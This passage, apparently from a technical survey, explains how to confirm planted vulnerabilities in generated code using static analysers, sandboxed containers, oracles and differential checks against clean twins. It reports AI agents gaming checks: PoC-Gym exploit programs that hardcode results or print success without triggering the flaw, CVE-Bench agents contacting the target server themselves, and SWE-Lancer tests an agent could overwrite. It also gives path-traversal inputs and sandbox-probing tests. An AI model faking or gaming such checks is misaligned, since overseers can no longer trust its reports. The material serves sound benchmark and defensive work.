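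FormAI is the largest use of this method for labelling generated code. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) used GPT-3.5-turbo to write 112,000 small C programs that compile, and ESBMC to classify them. GPT-4 would have cost up to 60 times as much. Asking for a unique program tended to produce the same few exercises, such as adding two numbers, so the prompts combined a fixed part with a changing one. According to *VulnScout-C* (2026), the second version has 331,000 programs from nine models, covers 42 CWEs, and has few false positives because of the counterexamples.

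The flaws in the FormAI programs weren't planted. The prompts were meant to produce varied, ordinary programs, and the labels describe whatever ESBMC found. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024), which presents the second version of the dataset, doesn't give each flaw a single CWE number, because many programs have several flaws, and overflows in addition and in division share a primary CWE although they look different in the code. It includes a table that maps ESBMC's categories to the nearest CWE. ESBMC also reports software safety faults that an attacker may be unable to exploit.

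A counterexample alone doesn't verify a planted flaw, because small C programs written by a model tend to have unchecked input in several places, and a violation at any of them would produce one. The builder should require the violated property and its line to match the record of the planted flaw, then run the checker on the clean twin with the same properties and bound. For the flaws that ESBMC covers, a counterexample on the flawed program and a completed search without a violation on the twin are about the best static evidence available.

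### Measured accuracy on generated code

Firouzi and Ghafari also tested Semgrep on the hand-labelled samples where CodeQL had a recall of only 0.34. Semgrep found more of the flaws but was wrong more often, with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.54. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 210 samples and missed about 194. Because these errors nearly cancel out in the totals, Semgrep marked 60% of the samples as secure, close to the human reviewers' 61%. A verifier that used Semgrep to check each sample would still make all of these errors.

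Counting a flaw only when both tools reported one raised precision to 0.76 and lowered recall to 0.30. Compared with CodeQL alone, this removed about 30 false accepts but missed about 17 more real flaws.

*Static Analysis Guidance* compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with other evidence of insecurity, for working programs only. On SecEvalPlus, a set of Python tasks with security tests, 62.0% to 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these failures. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no syntactic pattern to match.

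High recall turned out to be no better sign. On RiskyPy, the benchmark of tasks picked to trigger analysers, the two tools flagged 89.6% of the working programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Of the flagged programs, 47.6% were insecure, against 45.5% of all the working ones. An alert barely changed the odds. (The verdicts on RiskyPy come from a language model. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 33, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

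Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*. They changed small parts of language models to make them write safer code, and measured the effect with 41 CodeQL rules, of which 29 were official queries and 12 were written for particular test scenarios in earlier benchmarks. To check the measurement, they inspected 40 outputs by hand, half of which CodeQL had flagged. CodeQL's results matched theirs on 37, with one false positive and two false negatives, giving a precision of 95.0% and a recall of 90.5%.

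Their examples show what sort of reasoning the rules lacked. CodeQL flagged this as a possible overflow:

```c
char buf[100];
double x = ((double) rand()) / RAND_MAX;
sprintf(buf, "%.2f", x);
```

The text has four characters because the value lies between 0 and 1, and the buffer has room for a hundred. In the missed case, the code reserves memory with `malloc` and uses the pointer on the next line without checking whether the allocation succeeded. A model checker that allows `malloc` to fail would find this flaw.

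The recall figure needs correcting before it is applied elsewhere, because CodeQL had flagged half of the inspected outputs but flagged far fewer in the actual experiments. For the unedited models, it passed roughly 63% to 79% of completions on the weakness types covered by the editing data. If 70 of 100 completions pass, and a tenth of those are flawed as in the inspected sample, recall is near 80%. It could be well below or above that, since the estimate depends on two missed flaws among 20 outputs.

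Even 80% is far above 0.34, most likely because the rules matched the flaws more closely. Sun and colleagues gave the models prompts with the imports and function signatures already in place, discarded whatever didn't compile, and ran queries specific to each scenario's CWE. The tasks behind Firouzi and Ghafari's samples were not chosen to suit the scanners. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found CodeQL queries for only some of its target CWEs and used GPT-4o as a second detector.

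### Reported and exploitable

An analyser can correctly report a flaw that nobody can exploit. Hermann and colleagues checked whether the papers that introduced the 246 analysers in their study, all published by the end of 2024, reported exploitable flaws. Only 11.8% of the papers claimed to have found an exploitable vulnerability, and 18.3% reported one that developers had confirmed or that had been added to the public vulnerability list.

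These are shares of papers, not of alerts, so they don't mean that 88% of what static analysers report is harmless. A paper that never tried an exploit counts the same as one that tried and failed. The count therefore doesn't support the survey's summary that the detected vulnerabilities are "rarely exploitable", but it does show that researchers seldom check them. Only 43 of the papers measured precision and 39 measured recall, and 147 discussed no limitations.

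A data-flow report on a planted flaw is good evidence that input reaches the weak construct, but only weak evidence of harm. A clean scan doesn't prove the code is safe either. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli et al., 2026) studies code that passes static checks and then fails when it runs.

### Flaws that escape the rules

Data flow analysis is little help in finding the missing ownership check that a text search also misses. The invoice number travels from the request to the database whether or not the program compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in user. The tool would have to recognise that comparison, which could be an `if` statement, a decorator on the function, a condition inside the database query, or a layer that handles every request before it reaches the function. It would also need the rules for who is allowed to see what, and these may not be in the code. For example,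 an accountant may be entitled to open every invoice.

Weak randomness has a different cause. Take this line:

```python
code = "".join(random.choices(ALPHABET, k=8))
```

Python's `random` module produces numbers that an attacker can predict after seeing enough of them. Storing one in a variable called `code` is a vulnerability if the code is used to reset a password, but not if it names a colour scheme. The syntax tree is identical in both cases, so a rule that matches on the tree has to flag every such call or none. Taint analysis could treat `random` as the source and the password reset as the sink, but often the only clue to the sink is a variable name.

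Research has also focused more on failures to neutralise input than on access control or randomness. Input failures appear 316 times in the survey's tally of targeted weaknesses, compared with 82 times for access control and 7 for randomness.

### A rule for one planted flaw

A general scan has to work on unfamiliar programs, so its sources, sinks and filters are guesses about what is usual, and it reports on everything it covers. On BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks, the most frequent Semgrep alert was for servers that listen on all network addresses, which the task required. A verifier that counts any alert as confirmation would accept such a program even if the intended flaw were missing.

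Whoever plants a flaw can write a custom rule from the record, which lists the mechanism, source, sink and line. In the running example, the rule can require one flow from the parameter `name` to a `replace` call that matches the Semgrep rule above, and another from the result of that call to `open`. This rule reports `files.py` and ignores the clean twin. It also ignores a sample with the looping filter, which absolute paths still get through, because the record excludes absolute paths. The builder should also list `commonpath` as a containment check. Otherwise the rule would report a sample as flawed even if it adds a proper check after the weak `replace`.

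Even the missing ownership check comes within reach. If the original program calls `check_owner(invoice_id)` before it loads an invoice, and the planted flaw is the removal of that call, these patterns find it:

```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern: db.get_invoice($ID)
  - pattern-not-inside: |
      check_owner($ID)
      ...
```

No general scanner could contain this rule, because `check_owner` exists only in this program. Of the 246 analysers in the survey, 240 have checks built into their own code, so a builder who wants custom rules is better off with a tool designed for them, such as Semgrep or CodeQL.

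A rule this narrow will reject samples that express the flaw in another form. The builder should write the rule from the record, try it on a few hand-made pairs, and then leave it unchanged even after looking at the rejects, because a rule adjusted until it fits the samples no longer tests them.

The model that plants the flaw should not receive the rule's verdicts either. *Static Analysis Guidance* tested the reverse by feeding alerts to models so that they would write safer code. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only 2 of them. A model told to try again until the rule fires can likewise be expected to produce code that matches the rule without containing the flaw.

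## Checking by running the code in a sandbox

Static checks give only weak evidence of harm, so the next step is to run the sample. A script sends the triggering input and checks whether the harm named in the record occurred, for example whether the sample returned the contents of a secret file.

If the flaw's expected effects appear when the code runs, there is little doubt that the sample contains it. If they don't, the sample may lack the flaw, but the input may also have been wrong, or the program may never have started properly. Much of the work is telling these cases apart.

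### The procedure

The sample runs in a container, which is a group of processes with its own file system and limited access to the rest of the machine. The steps are:

1. Build a container image with the language version, libraries and system packages that the sample needs, and pin the version of each.
2. Run the ordinary tests from the record. If they fail, stop, because a broken program may resist an attack for the wrong reason.
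3. Set up whatever the oracle needs, such as a secret file, and send the triggering input.
4. Save the output, the exit code, the running time and any changes to files or databases.
5. Delete the container and repeat the attack in a fresh one, several times.
6. Record "triggered", "not triggered" or "could not be tested", together with the input and the image's identifier.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows how test results can be wrong when the environment isn't fixed. OSWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate a computer, relied on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section, making one agent's score there 28 percentage points too low. Data left over from earlier runs can also affect results. KernelBench, which tests model-written GPU code, left the correct answers in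 GPU memory, where the code under test could pick them up. In a verifier, a marker file left by the previous sample could make the next one look exploited.

The third verdict matters because a sample that fails to run hasn't been tested for the flaw and shouldn't be counted as free of it. If 200 of 1,000 samples fail because a library is missing, the builder needs a new image, and the samples may be fine. As with static scans, this mistake does the most damage with clean twins, because a twin that never starts can't trigger the flaw and so appears clean.

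### The example in a container

The file-reading function needs a small driver, `call.py`:

```python
import sys
from files import read_user_file

sys.stdout.write(read_user_file(sys.argv[1]))
```

On the host machine, a grading script creates a folder `data` that contains `secret.txt` and a subfolder `files` with the ordinary reports. It writes a new random string into `secret.txt` for every run. Then it starts the container:

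```text
docker run --rm --network none --memory 256m --cpus 1 \
  --pids-limit 64 --read-only --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  -v "$PWD/data:/srv/app:ro" -v "$PWD/code:/code:ro" \
  python:3.13-slim timeout 10 python /code/call.py "....//secret.txt"
```

(For a published dataset, the image's digest should replace the tag `python:3.13-slim`, because the maintainers can move a tag to a newer build.)

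These are the results for `files.py`:

| Input and set-up | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` | prints the report | ordinary test passed |
| `../secret.txt` | `FileNotFoundError` | not triggered |
| `....//secret.txt` | prints the random string | triggered |
| `....//secret.txt`, but the `files` folder is missing | `FileNotFoundError` | could not be tested |
| `....//secret.txt`, but the sandbox user can't read `secret.txt` | `PermissionError` | could not be tested |

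A verifier that tries only the textbook attack, `../secret.txt`, wrongly rejects this code. The tester should instead derive the input from the mechanism described in the record.

It is easy to forget to create the `files` folder. Linux resolves `/srv/app/files/../secret.txt` one component at a time, so it has to find `files` before it can go back up. The ordinary tests catch this mistake because `report.txt` fails as well. They don't catch a `secret.txt` that the sandbox user can't read, so the set-up should also confirm that this user can open the file directly.

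The random string prevents a different error. When the `../secret.txt` attack fails, Python prints an error message containing the path `/srv/app/files/secret.txt`. A grading script that searched all the output for the word "secret" would count the failed attack as a success.

The driver calls the function directly, so it doesn't show that a web request can reach the function. To test that too, the tester can have `call.py` send the file name through Flask's test client, which needs no network. With a real web client, the tester has to check what the client sends. If the file name is in the URL path, curl resolves any `../` before sending the request unless the tester adds `--path-as-is`.

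The grading script stays outside the container, where the sample can't alter it. According to Zhu and colleagues, the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer kept its tests in an archive that the agent could overwrite, so it could score 100% without solving any tasks.

### Isolation, and testing the sandbox

The command above also limits what the sample can do. `--network none` blocks network access, the memory and process limits keep the sample from using up the machine's resources, and `timeout` ends it after ten seconds. The sample runs as an ordinary user, has none of the special kernel privileges that Docker grants by default, and can't change the files in the image or the two mounted folders. These precautions make sense even if nobody asked the model for malware, because a PoC for command injection runs commands of the attacker's choice.

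Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let code escape. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the sample and the host's kernel.

Isolation can also hide a flaw. If a command-injection PoC is meant to create a marker file but every folder is read-only, the injected command runs, the file never appears, and the verifier records "not triggered". Mounting one small writable folder from the host solves this and lets the grading script look for the marker afterwards. Testing a flaw that makes a server fetch an address chosen by the attacker requires a network, which can be a private one with no route to the outside.

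*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a sandbox's limits work by running 51 small Python tests that behave like hostile code. Of the tests, 19 try to read information about the system and its files, 17 try to change files or permissions, 8 try to contact the outside world, and 7 attempt dangerous operations such as filling the disk or becoming root. Each test's result is "Accessed", "Denied" or "Unknown". For the riskier actions, the tests use harmless stand-ins, such as checking for permission to write to a file instead of writing to it.

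The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, a platform for evaluating AI systems that uses gVisor, blocks nearly all network traffic and limits resources. Dyff stopped every outside connection and dangerous operation the tests attempted. But code in the container could read environment variables that included keys and IP addresses, and the researchers then reviewed whether the container needed them. On a research laptop without a sandbox, every kind of outside connection succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

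The tests check for careless settings. None of them attacks the kernel or the container software, so a clean result doesn't rule out an escape. They are still worth running in the same image and with the same options as the samples, because a single missing option can undo the protection the others provide.

### What counts as triggered

The oracle depends on the type of flaw:

| Flaw | Prepare | Triggered if |
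|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | a file with a random string, outside the permitted folder | the response contains the string |
| SQL injection | a database row that the attacker's account may not see | the response contains the row, or the row has changed |
| Command or code injection | a random name for a marker file or function | the file exists, or the function has run |
| Missing ownership check | two accounts, and an invoice that belongs to one | the other account receives the invoice |
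| Denial of service | time and memory limits that ordinary input stays well within | hostile input of the same size exceeds them |
| Memory error in C or C++ | a build with a suitable sanitizer | the sanitizer reports the intended error in the intended place |
| Passwords stored as plain text | an account with a known password | the database file contains the password |

Most static tools fail to detect a missing ownership check, but it is one of the easier flaws to confirm by running the code. The test logs in as a user who shouldn't have access to an invoice and tries to open it. This works wherever the check should have been, as long as the record states who may see the invoice.

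Growth in running time as the input gets longer is better evidence of a denial-of-service flaw than one slow run. The same input might finish within a fixed two-second limit on a fast machine but exceed it on a busy one. In Python, matching the regular expression `(a+)+$` against a string of "a"s followed by "!" takes roughly twice as long for each extra "a". A tester can time the match at several lengths and compare the results.

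The sanitizer has to match the flaw, because a build with the wrong one may execute the flawed code without reporting an error. Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, use AddressSanitizer for most memory corruption, such as writes outside an array. They use MemorySanitizer for reads of uninitialised memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for errors such as integer overflow and division by zero.

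Some flaws, such as hard-coded passwords, have no good run-time test. A password-reset code generated with Python's `random` module looks just like a secure one. To demonstrate the weakness, an attacker would have to collect outputs and reconstruct the generator's internal state, which is a lot of work to confirm something already visible in the source code. Race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first, have visible effects, but it may take thousands of runs to produce one. If a program leaks a password through tiny differences in response time, ordinary variation in timing can hide those differences.

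### How three benchmarks build their tests

*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 119 coding tasks that cover 31 CWEs in five languages. Its security tests run the program and check whether it finishes in time, whether AddressSanitizer reports a bad memory access, or whether an injected query has changed the data. Each task comes with a secure reference solution and at least one that works but is insecure. The secure solution must pass every test, while the insecure one must pass the functional tests and fail at least one security test. These requirements expose a security test that never flags anything, or flags everything, before anyone uses it on a model's code.

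They chose execution because static scoring had given unstable results. CyberSecEval's own analyser still flagged only 562 of the 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable, because many of the snippets were incomplete. They also tried a CodeQL rule meant to detect faulty checks on web addresses by looking for `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

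*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole web servers by attacking them. It combines 28 application descriptions with 14 web frameworks in six languages, for 392 tasks. Security experts wrote attacks for each application, covering 13 CWEs overall and 3.3 per application on average. Most attacks use only the application's public interface, so the same attack works whether the server is in Python or Rust. Others inspect the data the server stores, for instance by running a dictionary of common passwords against its database.

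Vero and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding static analysers: they miss real flaws and flag safe code, the good ones often cost money, and they must support the language and framework being tested. Even so, the researchers used a commercial analyser, Snyk Code, to find ideas for attacks. They started with a list of suspected weaknesses and extended it by examining solutions written by GPT-4o and by people. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

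A program can survive all the attacks and still be insecure, so the benchmark's security score is an upper bound. For the same reason, when flaws are planted, the number of samples in which the tests trigger a flaw is a lower bound on the number that are flawed, provided the oracle reports no false positives.

*SECODEPLT* (2024) contains more than 5,900 samples in Python, C, C++ and Java, covering 44 types of weakness. People checked about 1,600 of these. A language model then rewrote the task descriptions, renamed variables and functions, and reordered interchangeable statements, producing up to ten samples per original. The pipeline runs a vulnerable and a repaired version of each new sample. Both must perform the task, but only the repaired one may pass the security tests. If a sample doesn't meet these conditions, the pipeline generates a replacement.

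That last step is close to what a planted-flaw verifier does, and it catches rewrites that accidentally repair the flaw or break the program. The benchmark describes static rules as less precise than execution but still uses them for some flaws, including CWE-338 (weak random number generation).

The Python tests in *SECODEPLT* execute 90.92% of the lines on average, but a test can execute a flawed line without revealing the flaw. For example, calling the function in `files.py` with the harmless name `report.txt` executes every line of it.

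These objections to static scoring apply less to a rule written for one planted flaw, but even that rule can't show that the running code returns the secret.

### Where triggering inputs come from

Inputs written by experts are the most dependable and the most expensive. Vero and colleagues got more use out of each attack by reusing it across 14 frameworks. Someone who plants the same flaw in 50 similar programs can also reuse one input, as long as it doesn't depend on details that vary between the programs.

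A fuzzer runs a program on automatically altered inputs, keeps those that reach new code, and alters them again. Fuzzing suits memory errors because a sanitizer can check every run for them. It's a poor fit for `files.py` because the fuzzer would have to generate both `....//` and the name of the secret file, and opening the wrong file causes no crash. Desai and colleagues list what an expert must supply for fuzzing to be effective, including a driver program, a description of the input format, and good starting inputs. Symbolic execution, like model checking, solves for an input that leads to the flaw, but it struggles with large programs because the number of possible paths explodes.

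Fuzzing can also supply ordinary tests. For its C and C++ samples, *SECODEPLT* starts from the known PoC because that input is sure to reach the function in question. It alters the input in various ways, runs the repaired program on each altered version, and keeps the versions that don't cause a crash. Such a test shows only that the program doesn't crash on that input, unless someone also compares the output.

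Language-model agents can now do much of the expert's work. Desai and colleagues' system, PAGENT, receives the source code of a C or C++ project and the location of a suspected flaw. Static analysis first finds a route from the program's entry point to that location and a condition that the input must violate. The agent then writes a candidate input and submits it to a sanitizer build. If nothing crashes, the agent gets back the running time and a report of which code ran.

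In one case, the flaw was in a disassembler for the TIC30 chip, but the agent's inputs kept reaching the disassembler for a related chip, the TIC4X. The coverage report showed the mistake, and the agent changed the value that selects the chip.

PAGENT triggered 130 (64%) of 203 known flaws in ten open-source projects. The best rival agent, based on GPT-5, triggered 56 flaws, even though it had a written description of each flaw and a record of the function calls leading to the crash. Without feedback from running the code, PAGENT triggered 25% or 42% fewer flaws, depending on the underlying model.

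LLMVD.js, the tool in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, isn't told where the flaw is. One agent lists suspicious places in a JavaScript package, a second discards those an attacker can't reach, a third works out what the input must look like, and a fourth writes exploits and runs them. The tool produced valid exploits for 433 of 517 vulnerable packages, or 84%. The best conventional tool exploited 223, even though it was told which file to examine. Renaming variables and stripping comments in 143 of the packages reduced the number of successes only from 108 to 107, so memory of published exploits probably doesn't explain the result.

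Neither rate applies directly to planted flaws, because an agent that receives the full record, including the mechanism, source and sink, has an easier task than those the rates measure. But it will still sometimes fail, and a verifier that treats the agent's failure as proof that the flaw is absent will reject good samples.

### How a run can mislead

Missing dependencies usually cause false rejects, because the sample crashes on import before the attack runs. When an agent does the checking, they can also cause false accepts. LLMVD.js sometimes replaced built-in functions with stand-ins to make an exploit work when a package needed another operating system or a missing library. The exploit then demonstrated a weakness that the agent had introduced. A verifier should let the agent supply input but not alter the program or its environment.

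Testers should decide how to treat inconsistent results before they run the code. The flaw in `files.py` is deterministic, so if it triggers in only three runs out of five, something is wrong with the set-up and the verdict should be "could not be tested". A race condition may trigger in only some runs, so one success is enough to confirm it. If it triggers in one run out of five on average, ten runs will catch it about 89% of the time.

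A crash is a poor substitute for an oracle that checks whether the attack worked. In the container above, the successful attack on `files.py` prints the secret and exits with code 0, while the failed attack ends in a Python error with code 1. A verifier that treated a non-zero exit code as success would get both wrong.

A crash is stronger evidence when the flaw is a memory error, but it isn't conclusive. Desai and colleagues counted a non-zero exit code as a crash, and PAGENT's instructions were to keep trying until it got one. The researchers inspected crashes with exit codes other than 1 by hand. PAGENT also produced 32 inputs that crashed the repaired version of the program. The researchers suggest that the repairs were incomplete or that the agent had found other flaws. Either finding would be useful to a developer, but such an input can't establish that the planted flaw is present,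 so a verifier has reason to add a differential check.

Even a specific oracle can be too loose. LLMVD.js's exploits passed the automatic check for 490 of the benchmark packages, but the researchers rejected 57 of these after reading the exploits. Of 260 recently released packages, 84 passed the check and only 36 also passed the researchers' review. Path traversal had the largest drop, from 37 to 6. The researchers were deliberately strict, so some of the rejected cases may be real vulnerabilities. Across the benchmarks and a private collection, they rejected exploits for 69 packages. In 34 of these, the exploit gave the package a built-in object that an attacker normally couldn't supply. Another 20 had altered the environment, and 11 relied on internal code instead of the package's public functions. These exploits had real effects, but an attacker couldn't be expected to cause them in those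 ways.

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, had two errors of this kind. The first was in how it graded SQL injection where the attacker can't see the query's result. In this attack, the attacker adds a `SLEEP` command that runs only if a chosen condition is true, then uses the delay to tell whether it was. The grader searched the database log for `SLEEP`, so an agent could pass by getting the word anywhere into a query, even where the database never executed it. According to Zhu and colleagues, this overstated performance by 32.5%. A more reliable test sends one request with a true condition and one with a false condition, and compares the response times.

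The second error concerned attacks that make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server. The agents were on the same Docker network, so they could pass by contacting it themselves instead of attacking the application. The researchers became suspicious because agents passed this test consistently. Success rates fell by 10% once the server refused direct requests from the agents.

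Before checking any samples, a builder can look for such shortcuts by sending the verifier inputs that shouldn't succeed. For `files.py`, these include `report.txt`, an empty name and `../secret.txt`. If the grading script reports "triggered" for any of them, it is measuring something other than the flaw. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks because the correct outcome was an unchanged database.

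## Confirming that the flaw triggered is the planted one

If a sample returns the secret file under attack, the cause may not be the planted flaw. The attack may have used another weakness in the same code, or the test environment may be broken. For example, if the test server runs with logins switched off, any account can open any invoice, whether or not the ownership check is there. The script that delivers the attack can also cause the harm itself without touching the sample, which happens surprisingly often when a language model writes the script.

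### Scripts that fake the flaw

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das et al., 2026) had coding agents write exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Each exploit was a single Java program that was supposed to attack the project, check whether the attack had an effect, and print `[VULN]` if it did. In some runs, the agent also received a data-flow path from source to sink, and its program had to reach that sink.

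Of 338 runs, 116 produced a program that passed these run-time checks. The researchers then reran those programs while logging which lines executed, and compared the log with the known location of each vulnerable method. Only 65 of the 116 had reached the vulnerable method, covering 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities. The other 51 had reported a successful exploit without running the vulnerable code.

Some of these programs contained a vulnerability of their own. The archive library plexus-archiver had a flaw that let an archive entry with `../` in its name write a file outside the target folder. One agent wrote its own unpacking routine with the same mistake and attacked that. An agent hardcoded the expected result for a code-injection flaw in Apache Dubbo, a framework for connecting services, by supplying a fake JavaScript engine. Another program for Dubbo looked for the file that a successful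 attack would create but printed `[VULN]` even if the file wasn't there.

A subtler case involved plexus-utils, a library that can run system commands. It mishandled double quotes, which let an attacker inject a command. The agent's program found a file created by `touch`, but it had run that command through the library's intended function, not through the flaw.

The data-flow path helped reduce false successes. Without it, 52 of 60 runs passed the run-time checks, but only 22 of those also passed the comparison with the log, so 58% were false successes. With it, 64 of 278 runs passed the checks and 43 of those passed the comparison, so 33% were false successes. Gezgin and colleagues caution that the two settings differ in both the prompt and the test, so the path may not account for the whole drop.

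An attack script can also run without errors and still not trigger the vulnerability. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, 2025) tested three agents, each with three different models, on 80 known web vulnerabilities. Depending on the agent and model, 25.0% to 70.0% of the attack scripts ran, but only 8.8% to 21.3% triggered the vulnerability. With the combination that did best on both counts, 82% of the path traversal scripts ran and 27% triggered the flaw, while 25% of the SQL injection scripts ran and none triggered it.

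Much of the difference came from the environment, especially missing databases and logins. In a separate test on 12 SQL injection flaws, the same combination triggered 67% of them when the researchers supplied a login token and 8% when it had no login information. Newer agents will probably do better than these 2025 models, but a script that finishes without an error is still no evidence of a flaw.

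### The differential check

Running the same PoV on the flawed sample and its clean twin exposes most of these fakes, because an exploit that attacks its own code or always prints success will also appear to succeed on the twin. The comparison also catches an exploit that works only because the server's logins are switched off, as long as they are off for both versions. Gezgin and colleagues had a repaired version of every project but didn't use it in either of their checks.

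The differential check is less reliable when the sample has a second weakness. When the input is the absolute path `/srv/app/secret.txt`, `os.path.join` discards the base directory and `files.py` returns the secret, while the clean twin raises `ValueError`. The check therefore passes, wrongly indicating that the attack used the planted filter flaw.

The label for `files.py` is still correct, but only by luck. If the model had written a working filter, the same input would have given the same two results, and the verifier would have accepted a sample without the planted flaw.

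The trouble is that `files_clean.py` repairs more than the planted flaw. A minimal twin changes only the faulty mechanism:

```python
def read_user_file(name):
    while "../" in name:
        name = name.replace("../", "")
    path = os.path.join(BASE_DIR, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The table adds a third, more awkward input:

| Name supplied | `files.py` | Minimal twin | Full clean twin |
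|---|---|---|---|
| `....//secret.txt` | returns the secret | file not found | file not found |
| `/srv/app/secret.txt` | returns the secret | returns the secret | `ValueError` |
| `/srv/app/....//app/secret.txt` | returns the secret | file not found | `ValueError` |

The minimal twin shows that the attribution in the second row is wrong. The attack also works when the filter is sound, so its success isn't evidence of a flawed filter.

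The third row, an absolute path with a detour in it, gives a misleading result with both twins. The weak filter turns the name into `/srv/app/../app/secret.txt`, which leads to the secret. The minimal twin removes the detour completely, which leaves a path to a file that doesn't exist. The attack therefore fails on the minimal twin, even though it got out of the folder with the weak filter only because the path was absolute.

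To catch this, the builder can make another version that keeps the flaw but closes the route that the record excludes. Here, line 6 becomes `name = name.replace("../", "").lstrip("/")`, which turns absolute paths into relative ones. A valid PoV must still work on this version. Of the three, only `....//secret.txt` does.

The builder needs the minimal twin to attribute the attack to the planted flaw, and the full twin to publish as the example of secure code. The minimal twin can't serve as that example because it still lets absolute paths through. If a model planted the flaw by editing an existing program, the original can serve as the minimal twin, provided the model changed nothing else. Migliaccio and colleagues found with their smart contracts that the model often makes other changes too.

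Flaws that trigger only sometimes require more runs on the twin. If a race condition triggers in one run out of five, the chance of missing it in the twin falls below 1% only after 21 runs.

### Before and after a real patch

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents, is the largest use of the differential check. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, nearly all in C and C++. An agent gets a description of a vulnerability and the code from before the patch, and has to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. The input passes if it causes a sanitizer crash in the version before the patch but not in the version after it. According to *DeepDiff* (2026), the related benchmark CyberGym-E2E uses this rule to decide which vulnerabilities to include.

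A real patch can act like either kind of twin. The median patch in CyberGym is close to minimal, changing seven lines in one file, but the largest changes 3,456 lines. CyberGym also used a language model to filter out patches whose descriptions mention more than one fix.

Some inputs still pass the test even though they trigger a different flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined 1,286 inputs that had passed in a complete run with the model GLM-5.3. They judged that 89 had triggered a different flaw and that the evidence for another 10 was insufficient. Counting only confirmed hits on the target flaw lowers the model's pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. A patch that rejects malformed input early could produce such cases, because it would also block inputs that reach a different flaw later in the code, much as the full clean twin blocks absolute paths.

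Errors in the task made passes that hit the wrong defect far more common. For 338 of the tasks, Ding and Wu found materials that were inconsistent with the defect in the reference crash report. Among the 1,052 passes on tasks where they found no inconsistency, 39 (3.7%) hit the wrong defect. Among the remaining 234 passes, 50 (about 21%) did. A language model helped with these verdicts, so they may contain errors. The higher rate on inconsistent tasks is another reason to make sure the record of a planted flaw is correct before testing anything.

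The differential check can also reject a good PoV if the twin still contains the planted flaw. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 759 inputs crashed the patched version. Most presumably triggered some other flaw, but the researchers traced some of the crashes to 18 incomplete patches. In those cases the agent had found the right vulnerability, but the patch hadn't fully removed it. The researchers replaced those patched versions with later, fully fixed ones. A builder should likewise have someone look at PoVs that work on both versions before discarding the sample.

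Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also use a differential crash test in *CyberBinGym*, and they measure whether the agent can exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret string. They audit the agents' recorded steps to reject runs in which the agent gamed the test.

### Matching the error to the record

For memory errors, a sanitizer report is more specific than a crash because it includes the type of error and the function calls that led to it, usually with line numbers. If the planted flaw is recorded as a write past the end of a heap buffer in `parse_header`, a reported null-pointer error in `close_file` is probably a different flaw.

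The comparison should allow for some variation, because the same missing length check can cause a bad read with one input and a bad write with another, and an optimising compiler may merge a small function into its caller. When Wang and colleagues looked for incomplete patches, they used approximate text matching to find similar crash reports and then read those by hand.

A report shows where the program failed, which may not be where it went wrong. This C fragment is adapted from an example by Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*:

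```c
struct { char buf[16]; size_t len; } s;
s.len = strlen(input);
strcpy(s.buf, input);       /* planted: no length check */
int repeat = 64 / s.len;    /* also fails on empty input */
```

An input of 16 letters fills the buffer, and `strcpy` writes the zero byte that ends the string into the first byte of `len`. On an ordinary PC, this changes `len` from 16 to 0, and the program crashes on the division. AddressSanitizer normally doesn't detect the overflow, because the write stays inside the same structure. An empty input causes the same error on the same line without any overflow. A verifier that matches type and location can't distinguish these inputs, and would reject both because the record lists "buffer overflow, line 3".

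With 20 letters, the overflow puts a large number into `len`, the division works, and nothing crashes at all.

`files.py` has no sanitizer report, but the verifier can log the path that reaches `open`. The planted flaw produces `/srv/app/files/../secret.txt`, and the plain absolute path produces `/srv/app/secret.txt`. Logging only that `open` on line 8 returned the secret would not distinguish the two.

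### Whether the planted line ran

Tracing execution, as Gezgin and colleagues did, is an easy way to discard attacks that never run the planted code. It works for any language with a tool that logs executed lines. If the flaw is on line 6 and line 6 didn't run, the PoV triggered something else.

Running line 6 doesn't prove that a program exploited the flaw, since even a request for `report.txt` runs it. The 65 programs that survived in *PoC-Gym* had executed code in the vulnerable method but may not have exploited it. The comparison accepted any line in the method, so it was looser than a check on one planted line.

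If the flaw is a missing check, the builder can trace the operation the check should have guarded, such as loading an invoice, but legitimate requests run that operation too.

### Markers for the flaw's condition

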